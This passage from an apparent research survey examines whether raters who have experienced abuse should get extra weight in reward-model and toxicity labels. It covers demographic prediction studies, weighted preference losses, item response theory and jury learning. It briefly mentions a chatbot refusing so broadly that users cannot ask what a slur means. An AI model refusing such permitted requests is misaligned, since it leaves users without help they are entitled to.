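### Traits that matter only for some texts

Demographics may also predict poorly because their effects depend on the text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked for such interactions in four datasets, using up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features. Its regressions gave each rater and each text its own baseline and pushed small, uncertain effects toward zero.

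In the offensiveness and hate speech data, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters'. In the hate speech data, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A model with only one overall effect of age would miss this pattern.

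Maurer and colleagues fitted regressions to existing labels and didn't test predictions for new raters, so even a clear effect may have little practical use. They also split the raters of a third dataset, which covers several countries, into two random halves with similar backgrounds. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A trait that seems important in one sample may therefore matter much less in the next, even when the texts and instructions are identical.

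### Predicting averages instead of individuals

Background can predict a group's average rating much better than it predicts one person's rating. For the two groups that average 3.5 and 3.0, knowing a rater's group reduces the typical error in predicting that rater's score by only 3%. But when predicting the average score of 100 raters from the same group, knowing the group reduces the typical error from 0.27 to 0.10, because the differences between individuals mostly cancel out.

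Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found a similar pattern in three datasets. They asked language models to predict whether each rater would call a text offensive, with or without the rater's demographics. The table shows results for models prompted without further training. In the version with demographics, the model also had to reason about how the rater's background might affect the judgment.

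| Prediction | Measure | Without demographics | With demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's label | Accuracy | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Share of a group finding a text offensive | Squared error | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Share of all raters finding a text offensive | Squared error | 0.191 | 0.128 |

The accuracy figure weights offensive and inoffensive labels equally. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result for individuals to the amount of personal variation. No single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

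The bottom row is harder to interpret. Averaging over all raters largely cancels out differences between groups too, so knowing those differences shouldn't help much. The improvement may come partly from how the researchers combined the predictions. Without background information, the model has no basis for varying its answers between raters. If 40% of raters find a text offensive and the model answers "no" for everyone, its squared error is 0.16. If adding backgrounds leads it to answer "yes" for 20% of raters, the error falls to 0.04, even if none of those raters found the text offensive.

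Some evidence suggests that demographics simply led the models to predict more disagreement. Without demographics, the models predicted that 37.1% of the texts would offend fewer than 10% of raters. With demographics and reasoning, that share fell to 25.6%, closer to the true figure of 16.8%. Testing the models with shuffled backgrounds would help show how much of the improvement depended on matching each rater with the correct background.

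Wang and colleagues found that prompted models could sometimes identify texts that a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently. But the models' accuracy in predicting whether the group would be harsher or more lenient was less than four percentage points above chance, which is a weak basis for deciding which texts a particular group should review.

### Models prompted to judge as members of a group

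If background were enough to reproduce a group's judgments, a developer could ask a language model to answer as a Black woman or a graduate instead of paying to recruit one. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. For each text, it compared the model's probabilities for the five possible answers with the answers of real raters from the group, on a scale from 0 (the greatest possible difference) to 1 (a perfect match).

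Without any demographic instructions, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a demographic profile moved base models, which have learned only to continue text, closer to every group. It moved instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, closer to White raters and men but away from Black raters, Asian raters and women.

The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074. This is equivalent to moving about 30% of the models' answers one step further from the raters' answers on the five-point scale. For Black women, the loss was 0.087, the largest in the study.

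These models exaggerated real differences and introduced others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average, but the profile for Black raters raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the profile for women raised the models' scores by 0.039. A developer who used these models in place of women raters would see a difference between men and women that hardly exists in the human ratings.

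The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems might do better. But larger models in the study gained no more from demographic profiles than smaller ones did. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting models shouldn't replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.

Xu and colleagues asked models to rate texts from various demographic perspectives and added these simulated ratings to human training data. This improved predictions of ratings for offensiveness and chatbot safety, but not for doctors' communication with patients, where they say ratings depend on personal experience of healthcare. Randomly chosen demographic profiles helped more than profiles selected to represent different points of view, so the benefit may have come from having more training data rather than from reproducing anyone's perspective.

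### Experience of abuse as a predictor

Most of these studies left out raters' experience of abuse. Jaggi and colleagues asked about seeing toxic comments but tested the survey answers together. The PluriHarms scale combines being attacked with seeing others attacked.

Maurer and colleagues included having been a target of toxic comments as a separate predictor when they analysed three samples, which together contained about 16% of the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues. The effect of having been a target recurred across samples only in combination with the rater's opinion of technology's impact on society.

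This seems to conflict with the original survey, in which past targets rated comments more harshly. The smaller samples and the method's tendency to remove uncertain effects could explain the difference. The new analysis also included raters' opinions on whether each comment should be removed. If past targets want more comments removed because they find them more toxic, including those opinions could hide most of the effect of having been a target.

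None of these studies tested whether knowing if someone has been a target improves predictions for new raters. Researchers could test this with the existing toxicity data by training the same model with and without that information. The average improvement would probably be small, since having been a target typically explains well under 1% of the variation in labels.

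## Arguments for and against giving experienced raters more weight

People's backgrounds poorly predict how they will individually rate a text, so a developer who wants the views of people who have suffered a harm usually has to ask them. Whether their answers should count for more than other people's is a separate question.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) briefly give two reasons for giving experienced raters more weight in *When the Majority is Wrong*, which mainly presents a model for predicting the ratings of targeted groups. They argue that a group's members are typically well suited to judge whether a statement harms the group, because they would be the people most affected and probably have the most relevant lived experience.

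### Knowledge and standing

One argument for giving experienced raters more weight is that people who have lived through a harm recognise it better, so their labels are more likely to be right. This is a factual claim, and it may be false for some harms.

The argument from being affected holds that people who bear a harm should have more say over what others may do to them, even if they are no better at spotting it. For example, villagers might claim more say than passing drivers over a new road through their village, without claiming to know more about roads. Testing whether affected raters are more accurate therefore can't refute the argument.

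The two arguments often, but not always, support giving more weight to the same raters. The table applies both arguments to four people who might rate the chatbot's nickname for a Roma family.

| Rater | More weight for knowledge? | More weight for standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Roma woman whose neighbours shouted the slur at her | Yes | Yes |
| Content moderator, not Roma, who has read thousands of anti-Roma posts | Yes | No |
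| Roma man who has never come across the slur | No | Yes |
| Man whose classmates bullied him over his weight | No | No |

A moderator can have expertise without belonging to the affected group. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgments than raters without that background. People can acquire this knowledge through work or study. If knowledge were all that mattered, a developer with enough good moderators wouldn't need Roma raters. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong to leave them out probably accepts some version of the standing argument, that affected people are entitled to a say.

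An affected person can be mistaken. Suppose a Roma man mistakes a harmless pun on a street name for a slur. If the question is what the pun means, his label is wrong, and giving it extra weight would increase the error's influence on training. But he still has a claim to be heard on whether a chatbot should joke about his family at all. A developer who accepts both arguments would do better to ask the two questions separately and weight the answers differently.

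### Pooling information and voting

Unequal weights are normal when people pool information. Suppose a text is equally likely to contain a slur or not, and raters make mistakes independently. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is then ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate rater should therefore outweigh three of the less accurate raters who disagree, but not four. If the less accurate raters all make the same mistake because none of them has heard the word, their agreement should count for even less.

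A fact-checking programme on the social network X shows how a system can learn such weights. In Community Notes, contributors write notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. The algorithm estimates each rater's general generosity and ideological leaning, removes their effects, and gives every rater equal influence over the estimate of a note's quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, replaced that equality with weights based on track record:

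rating = average + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's ideology × note's ideology) + noise

Raters have high sensitivity if their ratings, once the other terms are removed, closely follow the quality estimates that the model learns from everyone's ratings. The researchers tested the new method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes. For heavily rated notes, it matched the old method's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. The notes' true quality is unknown, so the tests on real data measured how quickly and reliably the estimates settled.

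These weights don't depend on anyone's identity, which makes them attractive for the knowledge argument. But they could work against raters who know something the rest of the pool doesn't. If most raters have never heard a slur, those who have will disagree with the pool's estimates on the posts where they are right. The model might treat their objections as noise, or as ideology if the people who know the slur also tend to share political views. To find out who recognises a rare slur, a developer needs test items whose answers come from outside the pool.

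Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters truly want different things, training a reward model on their choices is a collective decision rather than an estimate of one truth. On a pure question of values, no rater is more accurate than another. Collective decisions usually give everyone an equal vote, as elections do regardless of how well informed each citizen is.

For the standing argument, the obvious reason to depart from that default is that the stakes are unequal. If three raters find the nickname mildly amusing and two find it degrading, an equal vote favours the nickname even though the two have far more to lose. How much this matters depends on the kind of label. A choice between two replies doesn't record how strongly a rater feels, so extra weight can restore some of that information. Severity scores already record some of it. If the two insulted raters give the nickname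 a 5 for harm and the others give it a 1, the average is 2.6. Doubling the weight of the insulted raters raises the average to 3.3, but partly by counting the strength of their objection twice.

### Favouritism toward one's own group

One objection is that people are too lenient about abuse aimed at others and too sensitive to criticism of their own side. Enock, Margetts and Bright tested this in five experiments with about 1,600 Americans in total (*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, 2026). Participants read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments below a news story and flagged those they found offensive and would normally report. In the first four experiments, half the participants saw comments aimed at their own side of a dispute, and half saw the same comments aimed at the other side. In the fifth, everyone saw both.

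| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, with both sides attacked in the same feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

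Special knowledge can't easily explain these gaps, because the wording was almost identical for both sides and anyone can understand a call to hang all of a party's supporters. Belonging to the attacked side seems to have been enough to change people's judgments.

People on the attacked side were more accurate on the abusive comments, though, since the researchers had written all of them as abuse. But they also wrongly flagged more of the mild criticism. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are abusive and the rest are mild criticism. At the rates in the vaccination experiment, people reading comments aimed at their own side would correctly flag about 28 abusive comments and wrongly flag about 27 critical ones. People reading comments aimed at the other side would flag about 25 abusive comments and 4 critical ones. A developer who relied on the attacked side would therefore catch about three more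 abusive comments but wrongly flag about 23 more critical ones.

The best reply is that equal weights don't remove favouritism. If outsiders make up 95% of a pool, equal weighting mostly preserves their indifference to abuse of other people. Developers can also try to reduce the bias directly. In the abortion experiments, showing both sides' abuse together shrank the gap for abusive comments from 11.7 percentage points to 3.8. Developers could mix texts about different groups in each rater's batch, or include matched texts that differ only in their target to estimate how much each rater favours their own group.

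The experiments also provide little evidence about lived experience. Enock and colleagues grouped people by opinion and didn't ask whether anyone had attacked them for their views. Not every group showed the bias, either. Republicans flagged 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46% of each.

### Desensitisation

Experience might also dull people's judgment. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, people who had seen abusive comments were more lenient than people who hadn't. Fleisig and colleagues also cite Waseem's finding that less experienced raters were more likely to label posts as hate speech. Both results could reflect desensitisation, but experienced raters may instead have learned to tell real hatred from rough language. Enock and colleagues note that the wider evidence conflicts. Some studies find that frequent exposure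 weakens emotional reactions and makes people less likely to report abuse, while others find that distress grows with exposure.

Even where desensitisation is real, a weaker reaction doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. A nurse who no longer flinches at wounds can still tell which ones are infected. Desensitisation is a more serious concern when raters are asked how upsetting a message is, because someone used to threats may underestimate their effect on a teenager receiving one for the first time. Raters would rely less on their own reactions if they were asked what the message means or what its sender is likely to do next.

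Affected raters' claim to extra weight doesn't depend on how strongly they react. A woman who has grown used to abuse still has to live with it, so her lenient vote should get the same extra weight as a harsh one. A developer who gives extra weight only to affected raters who object has decided to make the labels stricter.

### Disagreement among the people affected

The studies of reclaimed slurs and disability showed that people with a close connection to a harm can disagree sharply about it. When they do, giving them more weight won't produce a clear answer, and if they split evenly, it will pull the result toward a tie.

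However, forcing raters to pick one answer can exaggerate their disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to 107 locally relevant questions. Each question had three replies, and three people judged whether each reply was acceptable. For 79% of the questions, at least two replies had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a reply that most of the raters accepted.

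The researchers connect this to Malaysia's mix of cultures, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The study does show that people with different favourites may accept the same reply. Raters affected by a harm might likewise prefer different jokes but agree on which ones are tolerable.

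Fleisig and colleagues suggest treating disagreement within the targeted group as information. A text that divides people with relevant experience may need closer review, for example by a human moderator. This seems better than giving more weight to the few members who happened to be in the rater pool.

### Spokespersons and the burden of rating

Extra weight can make a few raters' opinions stand in for those of millions of people. If 2 of 100 raters are Roma and each counts ten times as much as anyone else, those two supply 17% of the total weight. One may hate all jokes about ethnicity and the other may have been in a generous mood, but their ratings will be used in training as if they were the view of Roma people in general. Fleisig and colleagues warn about both tokenism and treating a group as a monolith. They say predicted group ratings should supplement broader recruitment and participation,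 not replace them.

Recruiting more people from the targeted group would reduce the effect of each rater's quirks, but it would also mean asking more people to read attacks on themselves. Someone who has received death threats might reasonably not want to grade them. Extra weight can reduce this burden. To have half the total influence, affected raters must provide half the labels at equal weight but only a quarter at triple weight. But each person's mistakes and moods then matter more. Good pay, warnings and the freedom to skip items would help too, although raters who skip the worst material will have less influence over it.

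Fleisig and colleagues note that members of a seriously persecuted group may be in danger if they identify themselves. Detailed questions about sexuality or background can also make individual raters identifiable. A scheme that relies on declared identity may therefore work worst for the people in the greatest danger. Asking about experiences instead wouldn't solve the problem, since a history of abuse can be just as private.

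### The claims of speakers and other users

Decisions about which text is harmful also affect the people who write it or want to read it. If a platform removes harsh but fair criticism of a religious group, both the critic and potential readers lose out. They can reasonably ask why only ratings from the group's members should get extra weight.

The standing argument, that being affected earns a person more say, applies to someone whose post is deleted as well as to the post's target. Sometimes the writer belongs to a vulnerable group, as when a filter wrongly flags posts in African American English. Fleisig and colleagues also point out that statements in which one group accuses another are hard to handle, because several groups may be harmed. Giving all of them more weight doesn't settle which group should prevail.

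Still, a user who is refused a degrading nickname by a chatbot can make one up, while a user whose post is removed from the main place where people discuss a subject may have no good substitute. The case for giving a joke's targets extra weight is therefore usually stronger for a chatbot's own jokes than for the removal of other people's posts. The case for chatbots is weaker if they refuse so broadly that a Roma user can't ask what a slur means.

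### Who decides which experience counts

Somebody has to decide which experiences earn extra weight. Opponents of vaccination receive abuse for their views and probably know its common forms, so both arguments for extra weight seem to apply to them as they do to Roma people. A developer who wants to treat the groups differently has to make a political judgment based on some other reason, such as a history of persecution or the fact that people can't choose their ethnicity.

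Fleisig and colleagues warn that an evaluator who chooses a "jury" of raters with particular characteristics may not recognise whom a text attacks, or may choose people who are likely to agree with the evaluator. If raters gain influence by claiming an experience, they also have a reason to invent it.

Developers can limit this discretion by publishing the rules before they see any labels and letting outsiders challenge them. Giving every rater equal weight doesn't remove the discretion, because whoever recruited the pool has already decided roughly how much influence each group will have. For example, a pool with three Roma raters can give different results from one with thirty, even with equal weights.

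### Patients and the public in health economics

Health economists have long faced a similar choice. To compare treatments, they score states of health from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health), then multiply each score by the time people spend in that state to get quality-adjusted life years. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Using the patients' figure would make keeping someone alive on dialysis look more valuable but a complete cure look less valuable, since the cure would add 0.44 per year instead of 0.61. For their own study, Riis and colleagues had 49 patients and 49 healthy people report their mood whenever a handheld computer beeped during one week. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.70 and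 the healthy people 0.83, a difference that wasn't significant. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis predicted −0.38. But the patients thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, so they seem to have overestimated how much good health would improve their mood.

Much of the gap comes from adaptation, the process of adjusting to a lasting condition. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, distinguish welcome kinds, such as learning new skills, from less desirable ones, such as expecting less from life or forgetting what full health is like. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no significant gap. Peeters's *Mind the gap* (2011), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found a small gap of 0.20 standard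 deviations. The gap was 0.67 when patients rated their own condition and 0.14 when they rated a written description. Sweden prefers to use patients' valuations, while England prefers the general public's. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments in 82 articles and concluded that patients are probably the more accurate source because they are better informed. They added that the popular argument that taxpayers should decide is about who should control spending and is irrelevant to how bad an illness is.

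That distinction also applies to knowledge and standing. Adaptation also shows that experience can change people's standards as well as inform them. Brazier and colleagues favour telling the public more about patients' lives before asking for valuations, much as a developer might explain a slur to raters outside the group it targets. In most of the studies they cite, this information moved the public's answers closer to patients', but they caution that this doesn't prove the answers were better informed.

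The parallel fails in other respects. Patients usually rate their condition as less bad than outsiders expect, whereas past targets of abuse tend to rate comments more harshly. Helgesson and colleagues dismiss the worry that patients exaggerate to get treatment, because patients' high ratings of their own condition make treatment look less valuable. Developers can't dismiss the worry about raters on the same grounds, because harsh ratings of attacks on a rater's own group serve that group's interests. Patients in these studies also usually describe a condition they are living with, while a rater judges a message that someone else may receive. Ratings of a message can also affect its author's speech, a concern that doesn't arise when patients rate an illness.

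### When each argument supports extra weight

The knowledge argument supports giving experienced raters extra weight when a question has a checkable answer and they get it right more often. Their advantage has to hold on harmless texts that resemble attacks, and it has to remain after the other raters have read a short guide to the relevant slurs and tactics. The extra weight should apply only to the kinds of abuse on which the experienced raters did better. It should go only to raters who show that advantage, whether they are affected by the abuse or are unaffected experts.

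The standing argument applies to disagreements that remain after everyone has the same information. It supports extra weight when the harm to one group is much more serious than the burden a restriction puts on everyone else, and when the labels don't already reflect that difference. The weight should go to the people who would bear the harm, including those who have never suffered it and those who don't object to the text. Past harm matters here only if it makes a person more likely to be harmed again or makes another attack hurt more. In the nickname example, the two raters who recognise the slur know what the word means, so the developer has reason to trust them on that. The standing argument is a reason to also consult Roma people about whether the chatbot should use the word.

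## Methods for weighting raters in a reward model

A developer who decides that some raters should count for more can build that decision into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss has one term for each comparison, so a rater who judges 300 pairs has ten times as much influence as one who judges 30. The weighted version first averages each rater's terms over that rater's own comparisons. It then multiplies the average by a rater weight, a number that makes one rater's labels count for more or less than another's:

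loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/nᵢ) × Σ −log P(winner preferred to loser)

The outer sum runs over the raters and the inner sum over the nᵢ comparisons that rater i made. The rater's weight is wᵢ, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability. If every weight is 1, all raters have equal influence regardless of how many pairs they judged. The same weights work in DPO, whose loss also has one term for each comparison.

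To see what the weights do, suppose that every rater judges the same single pair, answers A and B. Let W_A and W_B be the total weights of the raters who prefer A and B, and let p be the reward model's probability that a rater prefers B. The loss is then:

−W_B log p − W_A log(1 − p)

The weighted loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where W_B/p = W_A/(1 − p), or p = W_B/(W_A + W_B). So p, the fitted preference for B, is B's share of the weighted vote. The reward gap r(B) − r(A) is the log-odds of that share, ln(W_B/W_A).

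Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived a similar result for groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A single reward model trained on several groups fits best when it matches the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Weighting raters changes those shares. With many pairs, the model matches the average only approximately, because one set of rewards has to fit every pair. For example, if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three majorities.

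### A worked example

Of 100 raters, 10 have lived through the harm in question. Answer B is preferred by 80% of those ten and 40% of the other 90. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the ten raters' weight and leaves everyone else's at 1.

| Weight of experienced raters | Weighted votes for B | Total weight | B's share | Reward gap, r(B) − r(A) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
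| 1 | 8 + 36 = 44 | 100 | 44% | −0.24 | 100 |
| 3 | 24 + 36 = 60 | 120 | 50% | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 72 + 36 = 108 | 180 | 60% | 0.41 | 36 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted pool's. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 10 raters have a weight of 9 and 90 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 180² / (10 × 81 + 90 × 1), or 36. The formula assumes that all raters' votes have the same variance.

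A weight of 9 gives the ten experienced raters half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on each of them. If two of the eight who preferred B switched to A, the answers would tie. With equal weights, the same switch would lower B's share only from 44% to 42%. No weight can raise B's share above 80%, its share among the experienced raters.

Training magnifies these small reward gaps. If β, the strength of training, is 5, as in the nickname example, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would afterward give B 23% of the time if all raters had equal weight and 88% of the time if the experienced raters had a weight of 9.

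### Why general severity cancels in comparisons

Suppose that a rater's general severity adds the same amount, s, to the harm they see in every reply. If the rater scores replies one at a time, s is part of every score. If the rater compares two replies, it disappears:

(harm of A + s) − (harm of B + s) = harm of A − harm of B

If experienced raters differed from the rest only in this way, they would choose the same winners as everyone else. Giving their labels extra weight would then reduce the effective sample size without changing the expected result.

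With absolute scores, extra weight does change the result, but not very usefully. Suppose the ten experienced raters score every reply half a point higher than the other 90. They raise the average by 0.05 points at a weight of 1 and by 0.25 at a weight of 9, so the extra weight adds 0.2 points to every reply's harm score. A developer could make the filter equally strict by lowering its threshold by 0.2 points, without losing any precision.

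So in comparisons, only a rater-by-item interaction can justify giving some raters extra weight. In the worked example, something in the two answers, such as a slur that experienced raters recognise, must make those raters judge the answers differently from other raters.

One kind of strictness still affects comparisons. Suppose raters choose the reply with the higher value of humor minus λ times harm, and experienced raters have a higher λ. They may then choose differently from other raters when one reply is both funnier and more harmful. This difference affects only pairs whose replies differ in harm, though it may look like general severity. General severity can also affect comparisons if a developer builds pairs from absolute scores given by different people, since a reply may lose only because a harsher rater scored it.

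### Separating severity from interactions

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods used in educational testing, can separate the two. Researchers use it to allow for strict and lenient examiners, among other things. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied it to the hate speech collection that Giorgi and colleagues later analysed. The full collection has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). Raters answered ten questions about each comment, covering matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The basic model is:

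log-odds of choosing the next rating up = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's leniency − difficulty of that step

A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get high ratings on it, as with the question about genocide. The last term accounts for some steps on the rating scale being rarer than others. The model can separate a rater's leniency from a comment's mildness because several people rate each comment. The scale was built on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of ratings.

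Sachdeva and colleagues then looked for interactions in three ways. They first fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, and compared each rater's leniency in the two sets. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a higher rating were 1.42 times as high for a comment targeting Black people as for an equally hateful one targeting white people. For the median white rater, the figure was 0.97. Liberal raters also tended to rate the comments about Black people more harshly than conservative raters did, so race was not the only source of interactions.

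In the second method, the researchers added a term for each combination of rater and targeted group. Most of these terms were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising because the 4,276 raters in this analysis had judged an average of at most about six relevant comments each. Individual rater weights based on estimates like these would mostly reflect noise.

Group estimates are more stable. The third method used a term for each combination of the rater's race and the targeted race. After allowing for individual leniency, Black, white, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly harsher on comments about their own group. Latino raters were not, even though the sample included many of them.

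These estimates can show a developer where groups differ but not which group is right. The model infers a comment's hatefulness from the same pool of raters, so when most raters are outsiders, the baseline largely reflects outsiders' judgments. White raters also had a positive interaction with comments about white people, so a rule that gave extra weight to every group with a positive interaction would give extra weight to white raters too.

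Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that developers could give more weight to labels from under-represented groups. They also suggest trying to bring majority raters' sensitivity closer to that of minority raters, so that members of a targeted group don't have to do all the labelling of attacks on themselves.

The same approach works for comparisons. A developer can add a term to the reward gap for each combination of rater group and type of item. Where that term is close to zero, giving the group's labels extra weight on those items would only reduce precision.

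### Weights that depend on the item

Several designs go beyond a fixed weight for each rater. They need different information.

| Design | What sets a rater's influence | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Matched weights | A bonus on items that match the rater's experience | Each rater's experience and each item's subject |
| Oversampling | How many similar raters the developer recruits | Each recruit's experience |
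| Predicting the targeted group's ratings | Membership of the group a text targets | Each rater's background and each text's target |
| Jury learning | The number of seats given to the rater's group | Each rater's past labels and background |
| Group reward models | The rule for combining the groups' scores | Which group each comparison came from |
| Reliability weights | Agreement with a reward learned from the whole pool | Which labels came from the same rater |

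With matched weights, a rater who has suffered anti-Roma abuse might count nine times on comparisons that involve Roma people and once on all others. If 2% of comparisons involve Roma people, the effective sample size stays at 100 for the other 98%. A fixed weight of 9 would reduce it to 36 on every comparison and would also give these raters extra influence over jokes about Sikhs or questions about cooking.

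The weakness of this method is that it depends on detecting the match. A keyword list will miss a new coded slur, which is where experienced raters are most likely to know more. The developer could ask raters how relevant each item is to their own lives, as Munir and colleagues did, but raters could increase their influence by claiming that everything is relevant. The answers also depend on the task. In that experiment, the average relevance score was 2.94 out of 5 among raters who went straight to the posts and 3.35 among those who first talked about their lives.

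Oversampling changes the pool of raters instead of the loss. If the developer in the worked example recruited 50 experienced raters and 50 others, and each group voted as before, B would get 60% of an equally weighted vote. This is the same share as with a weight of 9, but the effective sample size would be 100 instead of 36. Repeating the ten existing raters' labels nine times in the training data would not increase the effective sample size, because it is the same as giving them a weight of 9.

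Recruiting more people is therefore statistically better than giving a few people more weight, and it gives a better estimate of how much experienced raters disagree. But the developer has to find 40 more people who have lived through the harm and ask them to read about it.

### Predicting the ratings of the targeted group

When too few members of the targeted group have rated a text, a model can estimate what they would have said. Fleisig and colleagues built one from two parts, using the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues:

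1. A language model reads the text and names the groups it might harm.
2. The system looks for raters whose recorded background matches one of those groups.
3. A second language model reads the text along with a short description of each matching rater, including their survey answers, and predicts that rater's score from 0 to 4.

The table gives the average error in points.

| Prediction | Without rater information | With demographics and survey answers |
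|---|---|---|
| Any rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| A targeted-group member's score | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The targeted group's average score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The targeted group's scores on comments it found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Information about raters reduced the error in every row, but the error remained largest on the comments that the targeted group found offensive, which are the ones where a developer would most want the group's opinion.

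The first part of the system is a weak point. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. The errors in the lower three rows don't reflect these mistakes, because the researchers scored the system on members of whichever group it had predicted. If it mistook an attack on Muslims for an attack on women and then predicted the women's scores well, its error would still have been low. Language models have improved greatly since, so a current one would probably identify targets better, though it could still miss a slur that is rare in its training data.

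The second part may have succeeded partly by recognising individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one rater. The researchers split the data by comment, and raters labelled about 20 comments each, so nearly every rater in the test set must also have appeared in training. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models can use unusual backgrounds to identify raters they saw in training, and this model could have done the same. Its average error was 0.37 points for conservative raters and 1.24 for liberal ones.

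A developer could use the predicted scores as extra labels for a reward model. But these labels would represent the group that a text targets as a whole, not specifically the members who have been attacked. The model used raters' answers about having been targets of toxic comments to predict their scores, but those answers didn't determine which raters' scores it predicted.

### Juries of predicted raters

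*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built from the same toxicity data, that lets the developer choose explicitly whose opinions count. The developer fills the seats of a 12-person jury by specifying, for instance, that three jurors should be Black women. The system picks raters who fit the description and predicts each one's score for a comment, even if none of them has seen it. It averages the scores, repeats the process with 100 different juries, and takes the median result.

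Seats work like weights, and the developer can also make them depend on the subject, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment is about sexual harassment. Those women would then have half the total influence, like the experienced raters with a weight of 9. Drawing 100 juries reduces the effect of chance in picking jurors, but if only ten raters fit a description, every jury draws on the same ten. The system does not fill seats from a group with too few raters.

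A network makes the predictions by combining the text with representations of the rater and the rater's groups, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. Its average error was 0.61 points on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.81 for a version that represented raters only by their groups and 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was greatest for Black raters, whose scores the standard classifier predicted worst. The average error for this group fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

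Gordon and colleagues then asked online community moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that divided raters. Some of those verdicts would probably have differed even if the juries had matched the original pool, because the jury system is also a more accurate model. Its error was 0.27, compared with the classifier's 0.41, when both predicted the average score of ten ordinary raters. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original pool would show how much the composition mattered.

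*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the jury approach from toxicity scores to chatbot replies. Each juror's reward model is a weighted mix of a few reward functions that all jurors share. Adding a juror requires estimating only a few weights, so 20 comparisons per person were enough in Freedman's demonstration. The chatbot drafts several replies, every juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because the vote uses rankings instead of scores, a juror with extreme scores gets no extra influence.

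Freedman tested the system with simulated jurors whose values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries drawn from one century chose the same reply under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so in only one of three. So when jurors disagree deeply, the developer's choice of voting rule can matter, as well as the choice of jurors. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so we can't tell from the results how often this would happen with real people.

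The shared functions could also be a problem for raters with rare knowledge. If nobody in the original data recognised a slur, there may be no function that distinguishes it from a harmless nickname. The system then couldn't learn the difference from a new juror who recognises the slur, because it learns only how to mix the existing functions.

### Separate reward models for each group

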